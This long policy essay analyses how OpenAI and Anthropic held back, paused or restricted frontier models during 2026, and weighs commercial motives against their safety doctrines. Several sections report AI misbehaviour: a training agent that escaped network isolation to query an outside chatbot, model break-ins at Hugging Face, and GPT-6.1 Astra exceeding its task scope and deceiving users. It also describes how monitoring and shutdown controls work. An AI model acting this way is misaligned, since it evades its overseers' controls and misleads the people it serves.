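|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety policies | METR's proposal, the Seoul summit | A serious development programme, though not the best model |
| Safeguards when tests can't rule out danger | Similar test results at several companies | A model strong enough to raise the question |
| Testing each other's models | Shared research interests | Strong models of its own to offer in return |
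| Training models on stated values | Scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack | A model to train, of almost any quality |
| Hosting outside evaluators | The summer's incidents, OpenAI's earlier pilot, the White House document | Frontier models, and enough standing for OpenAI to respond |

The early safety policies and Altman's pledge are the most likely cases of companies following Anthropic's example. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, before Seoul and before any of these laws. That short gap suggests OpenAI was already working on a framework, but Anthropic's policy may still have influenced its timing and form. Altman's pledge on evaluators was an explicit response to Amodei. It also shows that such responses may promise more than they deliver, since Altman matched Amodei's promise within hours or days, but OpenAI delivered a narrower version two months later.

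None of these practices strictly required Anthropic to sell frontier models. When it published the RSP, its best public model was weaker than GPT-4. Magic, a coding start-up, also published a policy before it had released a frontier model. Anthropic could have given OpenAI private access for the mutual tests, and a company could let evaluators examine its best models without releasing them. Selling mattered indirectly, because it helped to pay for the models and made Anthropic a competitor whose promises OpenAI could not easily ignore. The case that selling mattered is strongest for the evaluators in 2026 and weakest for the safety policies of 2023, which spread furthest.

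## The models held back in 2026

In 2026 both companies again held back models, and these decisions left a much better record than those of 2019 and 2022. A government institute tested some of the models, OpenAI gave nearly exact dates for its pauses, and rivals released comparable models soon enough to show how much time holding a model back could gain.

Not all of these decisions involved withholding a finished model. OpenAI paused training twice and released its flagship GPT-6 Astra with the strongest hacking abilities locked.

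| Held back in 2026 | Who kept access | How long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Firms in Project Glasswing | Past the launch of GPT-5.5 on 23 April | Ignored it |
| Training of OpenAI's next models for release (August) | OpenAI, for smaller experiments | Two weeks | Anthropic said it had no need to match it |
| Strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra (September) | Vetted testers and defenders | Still restricted in November | Often did the same with their own models |
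| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models (20 September) | Nobody, for that work | 11 days | Could not respond until they heard of it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | OpenAI | Never released; a successor followed after 50 days | Kept releasing models |
| Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) | A restricted group at first | Not announced as a fixed period | Were already limiting access themselves |

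### How much time Mythos Preview gained

Anthropic admitted firms to Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable to Mythos Preview. Withholding the model therefore has a measurable purpose, which withholding GPT-2 or the first Claude didn't really have.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and by May it had finished the same attack in 3 of 10 runs. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so its partners had at most 22 days before GPT-5.5 went on sale.

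Ten runs is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's true success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%. The model may have been well behind Mythos Preview or close to it. Even at 7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though on a real network the failures might alert somebody.

The useful lead may have been longer than 22 days, because OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own servers, where it could refuse requests and close accounts, and because criminals needed time to learn what the model could do. Anthropic was also already training Mythos Preview in February, at least eight weeks before GPT-5.5 came out. But some of that time was spent finishing and testing the model, and defenders outside the company could presumably make little use of it. Three weeks to two months seems a fair range for the lead that the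 hold protected, with the lower end more likely for a skilled attacker.

Whether three weeks is useful depends on how fast people can fix software. Suppose the partners find flaws at a steady rate throughout the lead, and each flaw takes the same number of days to fix. The share they have fixed when the lead ends is then

share fixed = 1 − (days to fix ÷ days of lead), or zero if fixing takes longer than the lead

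| Days needed to fix each flaw | Lead of 22 days | Lead of 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68% | 88% |
| 14 | 36% | 77% |
| 30 | 0% | 50% |

The fixing times are invented, but a month is not pessimistic, because software makers often get 90 days to repair a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. A lead of three weeks mostly helps organisations that can repair their systems quickly. To help everyone else, the hold has to last longer or vetted access has to reach them earlier.

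It is unclear what defenders achieved with the time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* noted that outside researchers could work only with public models, so they could not measure how much the partners gained from the restricted one. One later case is discouraging because Hugging Face, a firm that much of the AI industry depends on, did not yet have vetted access when it had to analyse the July break-in.

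OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage they may soon lose. It also lists decades-old problems, including weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. A model that finds flaws faster doesn't fix these problems and may only add to the backlog of repairs.

OpenAI does not seem to have exploited Anthropic's restraint. Three weeks is far too short to train a frontier model in response, so OpenAI must already have been close to releasing GPT-5.5. It could have brought the launch forward, but there is no public evidence that it did. As in 2022, though less dramatically, one company waited while another was nearly ready, so the wait gained roughly as much time as separated their release schedules.

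### When the government did the holding

By early summer the US government was restricting releases too. Techzine's *OpenAI postpones GPT-5.6 and IPO* reports that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in phases, a story that first appeared in The Information. Altman told employees that only selected partners could use the model and that the government was approving them one by one. The government had already blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

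In principle, this solves the prisoner's dilemma, because when the government holds back both companies, neither loses its place to the other by being careful. But the restriction did not cover foreign developers. Techzine pointed out that GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had just published, came quite close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in general performance. That comparison did not cover AISI's simulated attack, so it does not show when the lead in hacking ends. It does suggest that within a few months of GPT-5.5's launch, people could download a model near its level and run it with nobody monitoring them.

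Approving customers one by one is also different from setting a safety standard. A company can work toward a standard because it knows what it has to show before release, but if officials decide case by case, it can only ask for approval.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's own slowdown began in July, immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face. It stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored these uses one by one. On 7 August it gave a second reason, saying that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

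OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and monitor more of what its models did in training. Before July, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored some training and testing that involved tools.

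OpenAI estimated in the post that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A significant number of projects involving Astra stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Most of these burdens would recur after the pause ended. A company can also keep up better monitoring while it sells models, so a rival can copy it more easily than a pause.

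No major rival joined OpenAI's pause. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim looks weak in hindsight, because Anthropic had disclosed the first break-ins by its own models less than three weeks earlier and later conceded that its audits had missed the problem. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that Meta was speeding up, in contrast to OpenAI's caution.

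The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had warned that commercial pressure might cut the pause short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying the model might be dangerous enough to reach Critical. It limited the most powerful cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI had made extensive changes in those weeks, so the quick release doesn't show that it gave in to pressure. The hold delayed one product by about a month at most, and perhaps less, because the launch date had never been public.

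The second pause showed that OpenAI's work in August, the time of the first, had greatly improved detection, but that stopping was still slow. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In August OpenAI had said that staff who received a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent escaping its network isolation seems to be the kind of event that rule was for. OpenAI has since built a central control that it says stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

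OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added two more layers of isolation. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said in mid-November that the company had "only recently resumed" training. OpenAI may have restarted its projects gradually, as it did in August, in which case the full stop lasted 11 days and some projects stayed paused for longer.

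Both pauses were well under way, or over, when the public heard of them. This made pausing easier for OpenAI, which did not have to tell competitors that it had stopped, but it also meant that rivals could not match the pauses because they didn't know about them. The same problem limited what Anthropic's silence could achieve in 2022. OpenAI could have avoided it by announcing each pause when it started and giving the conditions for restarting.

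### The version that didn't ship

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception.

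Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and "avoiding laziness". A model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it is also more likely to bypass an obstacle put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Customers might well have liked it, at least until it did something they had not authorised, so their ratings would not have reliably revealed the fault.

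OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it learned something from the sycophantic update of April 2025. After that update, it promised to block launches over behaviour even when other results looked good, and it appears to have done so with Astra, which it had already scheduled for release. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before Altman was due to give the keynote at OpenAI's annual developer conference, a time when a company would not choose to cancel a product.

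The hold was short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement and 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 would have appeared, depending on the planned date. Customers could use the original GPT-6 Astra throughout. By the time GPT-6.2 arrived, OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model in the same generation.

Rivals released models during those weeks, but they would have done so anyway. By mid-November Anthropic had reached Claude Fable 5.2. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat it by 5.5 percentage points on a test of long professional tasks, according to OpenAI's own results. If that is right, OpenAI skipped a version and still led on the measure it chose to advertise. It would then have lost much less by waiting than Anthropic did in 2022, when Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in a new market.

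GPT-6.2 also raised a new concern, because OpenAI says it is the first publicly released model to reach the High level in its tests of self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tightened its limits on dangerous cyber requests at the same time. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI fixed the original problem in the 50 days, because they can test GPT-6.2 but never had access to GPT-6.1. OpenAI could address this by publishing how often each version exceeded its instructions on the same tasks.

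### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Altman agreed and matched Amodei's pledge on outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right".

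The idea was already circulating in July, when employees of several companies signed a "Pacing the Frontier" petition and Altman said OpenAI might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared a coming explosion in machine intelligence to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted companies to coordinate. So Altman's agreement in September is weak evidence that Amodei persuaded him, because the break-in at Hugging Face had probably changed Altman's mind already.

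Other powerful people disagreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks thought the alarm was "becoming a panic". Critics also argued that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. President Trump called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", which made a binding American rule unlikely in the short term.

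AI companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but restricted access at first. That resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a restricted launch is weaker evidence of caution than a cancelled one, because a company short of computing power might also start with a few customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on 5 November and the GPT-6.2 models less than two weeks later.

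None of this strictly contradicts Amodei, because he asked for slower improvement, not for fewer products. A company could launch a model every week and still be slowing down if each one was only slightly better than the last. Outsiders can't tell whether companies are slowing down. To check, they would need a measure of capability that companies can't easily game, and its rate of increase before and since September.

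OpenAI offered a candidate measure in November, when it published figures showing how its models' perplexity had fallen over time. Perplexity is the text-prediction score it had also reported for GPT-2. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses the large gains from teaching models to reason in steps. A company could therefore slow down by this measure while its models improved quickly in other ways. The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

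Anthropic's best evidence that it has slowed down is that it put off pre-training new frontier models by six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from text, so delaying it postpones every product built on the resulting model. If a company began a pre-training run every six months, a six-week delay would make one cycle about a quarter longer. The delay was more than symbolic, though we don't know how much other work Anthropic did in the meantime.

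Anthropic's delay does not seem to have been a response to OpenAI. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had made the decision independently of any security incidents, while its spokesperson told Axios that the delay allowed for more security work. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic had planned that work regardless of the incidents. Both companies had slowed some training within a few months of each other, and neither had made its delay conditional on the other's. They could have gained more by agreeing on the delays in advance, since a delay that a rival hears about only afterwards does little to build trust.

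### What OpenAI wrote in November

The day after launching GPT-6.2, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it handles models between training and public release. The post divides this process into three stages. During research, the model trains and works in isolation from the internet. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can access company messages and source code. In external deployment, the public can use it. A model has to pass a safety review before entering the next stage, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training it or decide not to release it. The post gives GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pauses as examples, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

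In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Twenty months later it held back a model and presented that as good practice.

There is a good case that the doctrine always allowed this. OpenAI's texts of 2023 and 2025 both left room for restricting releases if the dangers grew. The company is also still learning from use. In July it wrote that tests can never perfectly match real conditions, so a developer should combine them with "limited, monitored deployment" before expanding access. OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 in 2019 was what people might do with a model that had not yet caused any trouble, whereas by the 2026 holds it had watched its models exceed their instructions. Someone who thought the caution over GPT-2 was excessive could therefore consistently support the decision on GPT-6.1.

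But two of the argument's premises have changed. In the 2025 version, the choice was between releasing a model and withholding it, and release was assumed to be the main source of lessons. In the November version, much of the danger comes before release. OpenAI now says it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. Most of the learning now happens inside the company too. Staff try the model first, and the company deals with what they find before releasing it to the public. This is still a form of iterative deployment, but it is much closer to what had been the main alternative, a longer period of limited access.

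OpenAI has also moved the burden of proof, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that a developer should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases. The proposal is nearly the opposite of what Brundage feared in 2025, which was that the company would demand overwhelming evidence of danger before it stopped releasing models.

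OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration for now because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each level brings complexity that the last one did not have, the previous model is a less reliable guide to the next, and the 2025 argument depended on the previous model being a good guide.

So the doctrine allowed OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an exception, but the reasoning OpenAI now gives for such decisions substantially revises the doctrine, though OpenAI has not described it that way. The extent of the revision will be clearer when a safety case fails on a model that OpenAI badly wants to sell and cannot fix in two months.

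OpenAI went further on 30 November, four years after launching ChatGPT. *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and thresholds that a developer may pass only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep the more careful companies from falling behind, which is close to what Amodei told Perrigo about the prisoner's dilemma. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it, and asked every frontier developer to commit to the same, as The Free Press Journal reports. It did not say who would enforce the limits. A few hours earlier, Amodei had published proposals for laws on the pace of development.

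### Models that stay inside

A company that withheld a model in 2019 or 2022 got little out of it except research, but withheld models are now more useful to the companies that keep them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The communities behind the proof-checking software Lean say they have verified the proof. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. A withheld model can also help write the code and run the experiments for its successor.

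*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. Some think the control problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models altogether. One proposal is to keep the best models in-house and sell what they produce in science, mathematics and business. OpenAI made a similar suggestion in 2025, which was to release tools that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

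Withholding models would prevent misuse by customers, but it would not stop a model from misbehaving during training or inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had never been meant for release. Withholding would also leave a few companies as the only users of the most capable systems. Altman warned in September that AI could concentrate power in a single person or company, and wide release has always been one answer to that risk.

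Pachocki still sees a reason to train stronger models. He thinks the world will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to stop rogue agents in real time, though he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument has the same form as Anthropic's original case for building frontier models, and the same weakness. A company can use it to justify the next model regardless of what happened with the last one, unless it says beforehand which results would make it stop.

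## Money, timing and insiders: the case for rationalization and the case against

OpenAI and Anthropic developed their doctrines while they were becoming rich. The table shows the main changes to the doctrines alongside the companies' finances. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* lists most of Anthropic's funding rounds.

| Date | Money | Doctrine and releases |
|---|---|---|
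| March to July 2019 | OpenAI creates a profit-making arm, and Microsoft invests $1 billion | OpenAI is releasing GPT-2 in stages |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens its GPT-3 interface, for which it later charges | OpenAI keeps GPT-3's weights private |
| April 2022 | Anthropic raises $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | Anthropic trains the first Claude that spring or summer |
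| November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy on the 11th | OpenAI launches ChatGPT on the 30th, while Anthropic is holding Claude back |
| January to March 2023 | Microsoft announces a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion; Google's investment of about $300 million in Anthropic becomes public | OpenAI publishes *Planning for AGI and beyond*; Anthropic explains its doctrine and opens Claude to the public |
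| September 2023 | Amazon commits up to $4 billion to Anthropic | Anthropic publishes the first RSP |
| March 2025 | OpenAI announces a round of up to $40 billion; Anthropic raises $3.5 billion | OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2 to a view it has given up |
| February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause and refuses the Pentagon's terms |
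| October to November 2026 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus and lists its shares | Amodei defends the race to the top against a critic |

The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion on its existing shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. So the people who defend the doctrine have gained a great deal from it.

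### What the dates can show

Microsoft invested in OpenAI five months after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, so the investment itself can't have prompted that decision. It might have influenced the last two GPT-2 releases, but in May, before the investment, OpenAI had already described its plan for a staged release.

The winter of 2022–23 is harder to interpret. Anthropic attributes the release of Claude to its competitors' progress, but it had also lost its largest backer on 11 November, 19 days before ChatGPT appeared. It presumably kept the money it had already received, but it needed new investors, and a product with customers would help attract them. It released Claude in March and announced another $450 million in May. Both explanations fit that sequence, and they may both be true. A launch plan or a letter to investors from before 11 November would help show how much each one mattered.

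Critics have relied most on the dates in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic had its pledge to pause when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion, and dropped it soon after reaching $380 billion. The writer accepts that a timeline can't show intent. Such comparisons also look stronger than they are, because Anthropic's valuation kept rising and would have been near its peak whenever the company dropped the pledge.

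Anthropic also raises money so often that many of its decisions would fall near a funding announcement by chance. From January 2025 until the listing, about 43% of days were within 30 days of a funding round, a stock-market filing or the listing itself. If a company softening its policy to please investors would certainly do so within 30 days of such an event, then by Bayes' rule the timing multiplies the odds of that explanation by 1 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.3. Someone who gave it a 20% chance beforehand would raise that to about 37%, so the other explanations together would still be more likely.

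The timing counts slightly against the simplest explanation, that Anthropic changed its policy to secure investment, because investors had committed their money 12 days before the new policy took effect. A better explanation is that it changed the policy with a stock market listing in mind. Anthropic had reportedly hired a law firm to start preparing for one (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025), and a company about to sell shares has a reason to remove a promise that could force it to stop its main work. This is plausible, but no public evidence connects the policy change to the listing.

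In the same month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, at some risk to its business. Someone who considers the funding round alongside the new policy could conclude that Anthropic surrendered to investors, while someone who considers it alongside the refusal could conclude that the company stood firm with billions at stake.

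### What insiders could know

Former employees can describe motives and pressures that don't appear in a timeline, but each of them saw only part of a company.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, until he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that two key members of the team left in 2024, complaining that OpenAI emphasised financial gain over reducing the dangers of AI.

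Leike was well placed to know how much computing power OpenAI gave to safety research. The company had promised his team 20% of what it had secured by mid-2023, to be used over four years. His complaint is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities after ChatGPT but weak evidence about GPT-2, because he joined only in 2021. It does not contradict the claim that developers learn from releases. He moved to Anthropic the same month, so he evidently did not object to building frontier models as such.

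Anthropic has since had departures too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, left about two weeks before the company dropped its pledge to pause. He wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. He must have known a lot about the company's safeguards, but he described the pressure in general terms, so outsiders can't connect it to a particular release. He said he had also seen it in himself and in society.

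Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that senior people in AI are at least as frightened in private as their public warnings suggest, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His account is useful evidence against the charge of hype that critics have made since GPT-2, but it also makes the decision to keep building harder to defend. Amodei said in an interview reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* that he mostly agreed with Coxon, who had called Anthropic the most responsible company and criticised the pace of the whole industry.

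Shaya Zarkesh has given the most detailed account of how a sincere company might rationalize. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in about August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the founders as sincere and Amodei as driven by care for the world. But in his account, people who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have a strong reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify compromises that keep it there. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might cause Anthropic to fall behind.

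According to Zarkesh, this gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI. The more it trusts them, the harder its own speed is to defend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If so, it matters who those people are. In the interview about Coxon, Amodei said that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge of the technology. He may be right about them, but someone who believes this will nearly always find a reason not to slow down alone.

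Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies given up because of competition. The first is the pledge to pause. The second is Anthropic's decision, later reversed, to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store a customer's conversations. Stored conversations can help a company detect misuse, so the reversal looks like a case of putting customers' wishes ahead of safety, though customers have legitimate reasons to want privacy.

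He thinks Anthropic accelerated the race by pushing the frontier and by making OpenAI and Google concentrate on automating AI research. He also credits it with valuable research, important precedents and some real sacrifices. He arrived two years after Anthropic held back the first Claude, so he can't say from experience why it did. His views also shifted during three months of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media, and those people may have influenced him just as his old colleagues did. His explanation is still more convincing than a charge of cynicism, because it could be true without anyone having lied.

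### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is a different kind of evidence from its blog posts because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. That liability also leads lawyers to add warnings to protect the company, so a long list of dangers proves little about the company's sincerity. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks fill 93 of the document's 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

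Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic attributed its revenue growth to new models in a draft of the filing. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and might fail to recognise which capabilities it should restrict. Investors therefore know that Anthropic may hold a model back, but also that it expects to keep releasing new ones.

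In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would host outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to build better AI. Anthropic had already set a similar condition for slowing down. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and Tech Trenches points out that three days later the company published a report proposing a pause that would depend on other frontier developers verifiably pausing too. Anthropic has acted a little better than this condition implies, because it delayed pre-training by six weeks without a matching promise from anyone.

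Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that the returns on its safety work were unclear, though the company believed "the market will reward it". Amodei had argued in 2025 that businesses want models they can understand and control. The two statements in the prospectus are compatible, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the uncertainty. But the race to the top depends on that reward being large, and after five years Anthropic couldn't tell investors how large it was. In an earlier magazine profile, reposted on Readwise, Amodei conceded that "you can't really fight the market head-on".

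Public shareholders will find it hard to force Anthropic to release a model. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that investors have to trust the founders. The arrangement also means the founders can't blame impatient shareholders if Anthropic rushes out a dangerous model.

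Anthropic faces stronger pressure from its own contracts. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and at that rate Anthropic would need about 13 years to earn the full amount. It also relies on a few large customers. Five of them accounted for a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026).

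Anthropic can still easily afford short delays, the kind of restraint it has shown so far, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Revenue had grown by 47% since the previous quarter. If it kept growing at that rate and a delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, the next quarter's revenue would be about 16% lower, a loss of roughly $4 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because customers would keep using the existing models, but even $4 billion is only about 3% of the cash. Anthropic has made a pause of several years far more expensive by signing contracts that make sense only if it keeps growing.

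### Calvin's list and Amodei's

A week before the prospectus became public, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Constantin (2026) explains in *I take responsibility* that Calvin was responding to Anthropic's defence of a leaked draft AI bill. Calvin listed nine things that seemed at odds with Anthropic's stated purpose. Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had helped safety and cost the company money. Mowshowitz discusses both lists on TheZvi.

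Four of Calvin's items are about growth: a team to design chips, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei said these were ordinary business and predated his September call to slow down. His reply answers the charge that he broke his word in September, but not the larger complaint that Anthropic adds to the race it warns about.

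The other five concern rules and candour. Amodei defended two of them, RSP 3.0 and a separate compliance framework, as necessary for flexibility. Calvin said the framework had no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the remaining three better, including the remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the break-ins by Claude models were caused by a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation. The first explanation was more comfortable for the company, as we would expect from motivated reasoning. One such mistake proves little, but critics should count it as evidence.

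The draft bill is Calvin's strongest point. He said it would override significant parts of state law and set an extremely high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought it also had good provisions but was not clearly better than no bill. The nine decisions Amodei cited in the company's favour include Anthropic's support for SB 53, a state law, and his call in June for the government to have the power to block releases. If Calvin read the draft correctly, it could have undermined both.

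Amodei's best example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. After Anthropic opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the administration moved to restrict its government business, according to Financial Express's summary of the filing. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence contracts. A court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate supply-chain designation. Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable visa decisions, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico.

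In February, Anthropic risked the hostility of a government that could do it serious harm. Investors were not put off for long, and valued the company at $965 billion in May, but the cost test depends on what it could expect in February. Taking that risk is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle ahead of money. However, the principle concerned how a customer could use its models, and a company could refuse to help with autonomous weapons and still build frontier models as fast as it can.

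The cost of the filters against biological weapons is easier to measure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) reports that Amodei put it at close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and that Anthropic's gross margin is 40%. If running the models took all of the other 60% of revenue, the filters would cost at most about 3% of revenue. Lost customers may cost more, because the filters also block legitimate biologists. Amodei says that competitors advertise their looser rules to win these customers. That supports his claim to have made a sacrifice, but it is a problem for his doctrine, because those rivals are gaining business by not following Anthropic's example.

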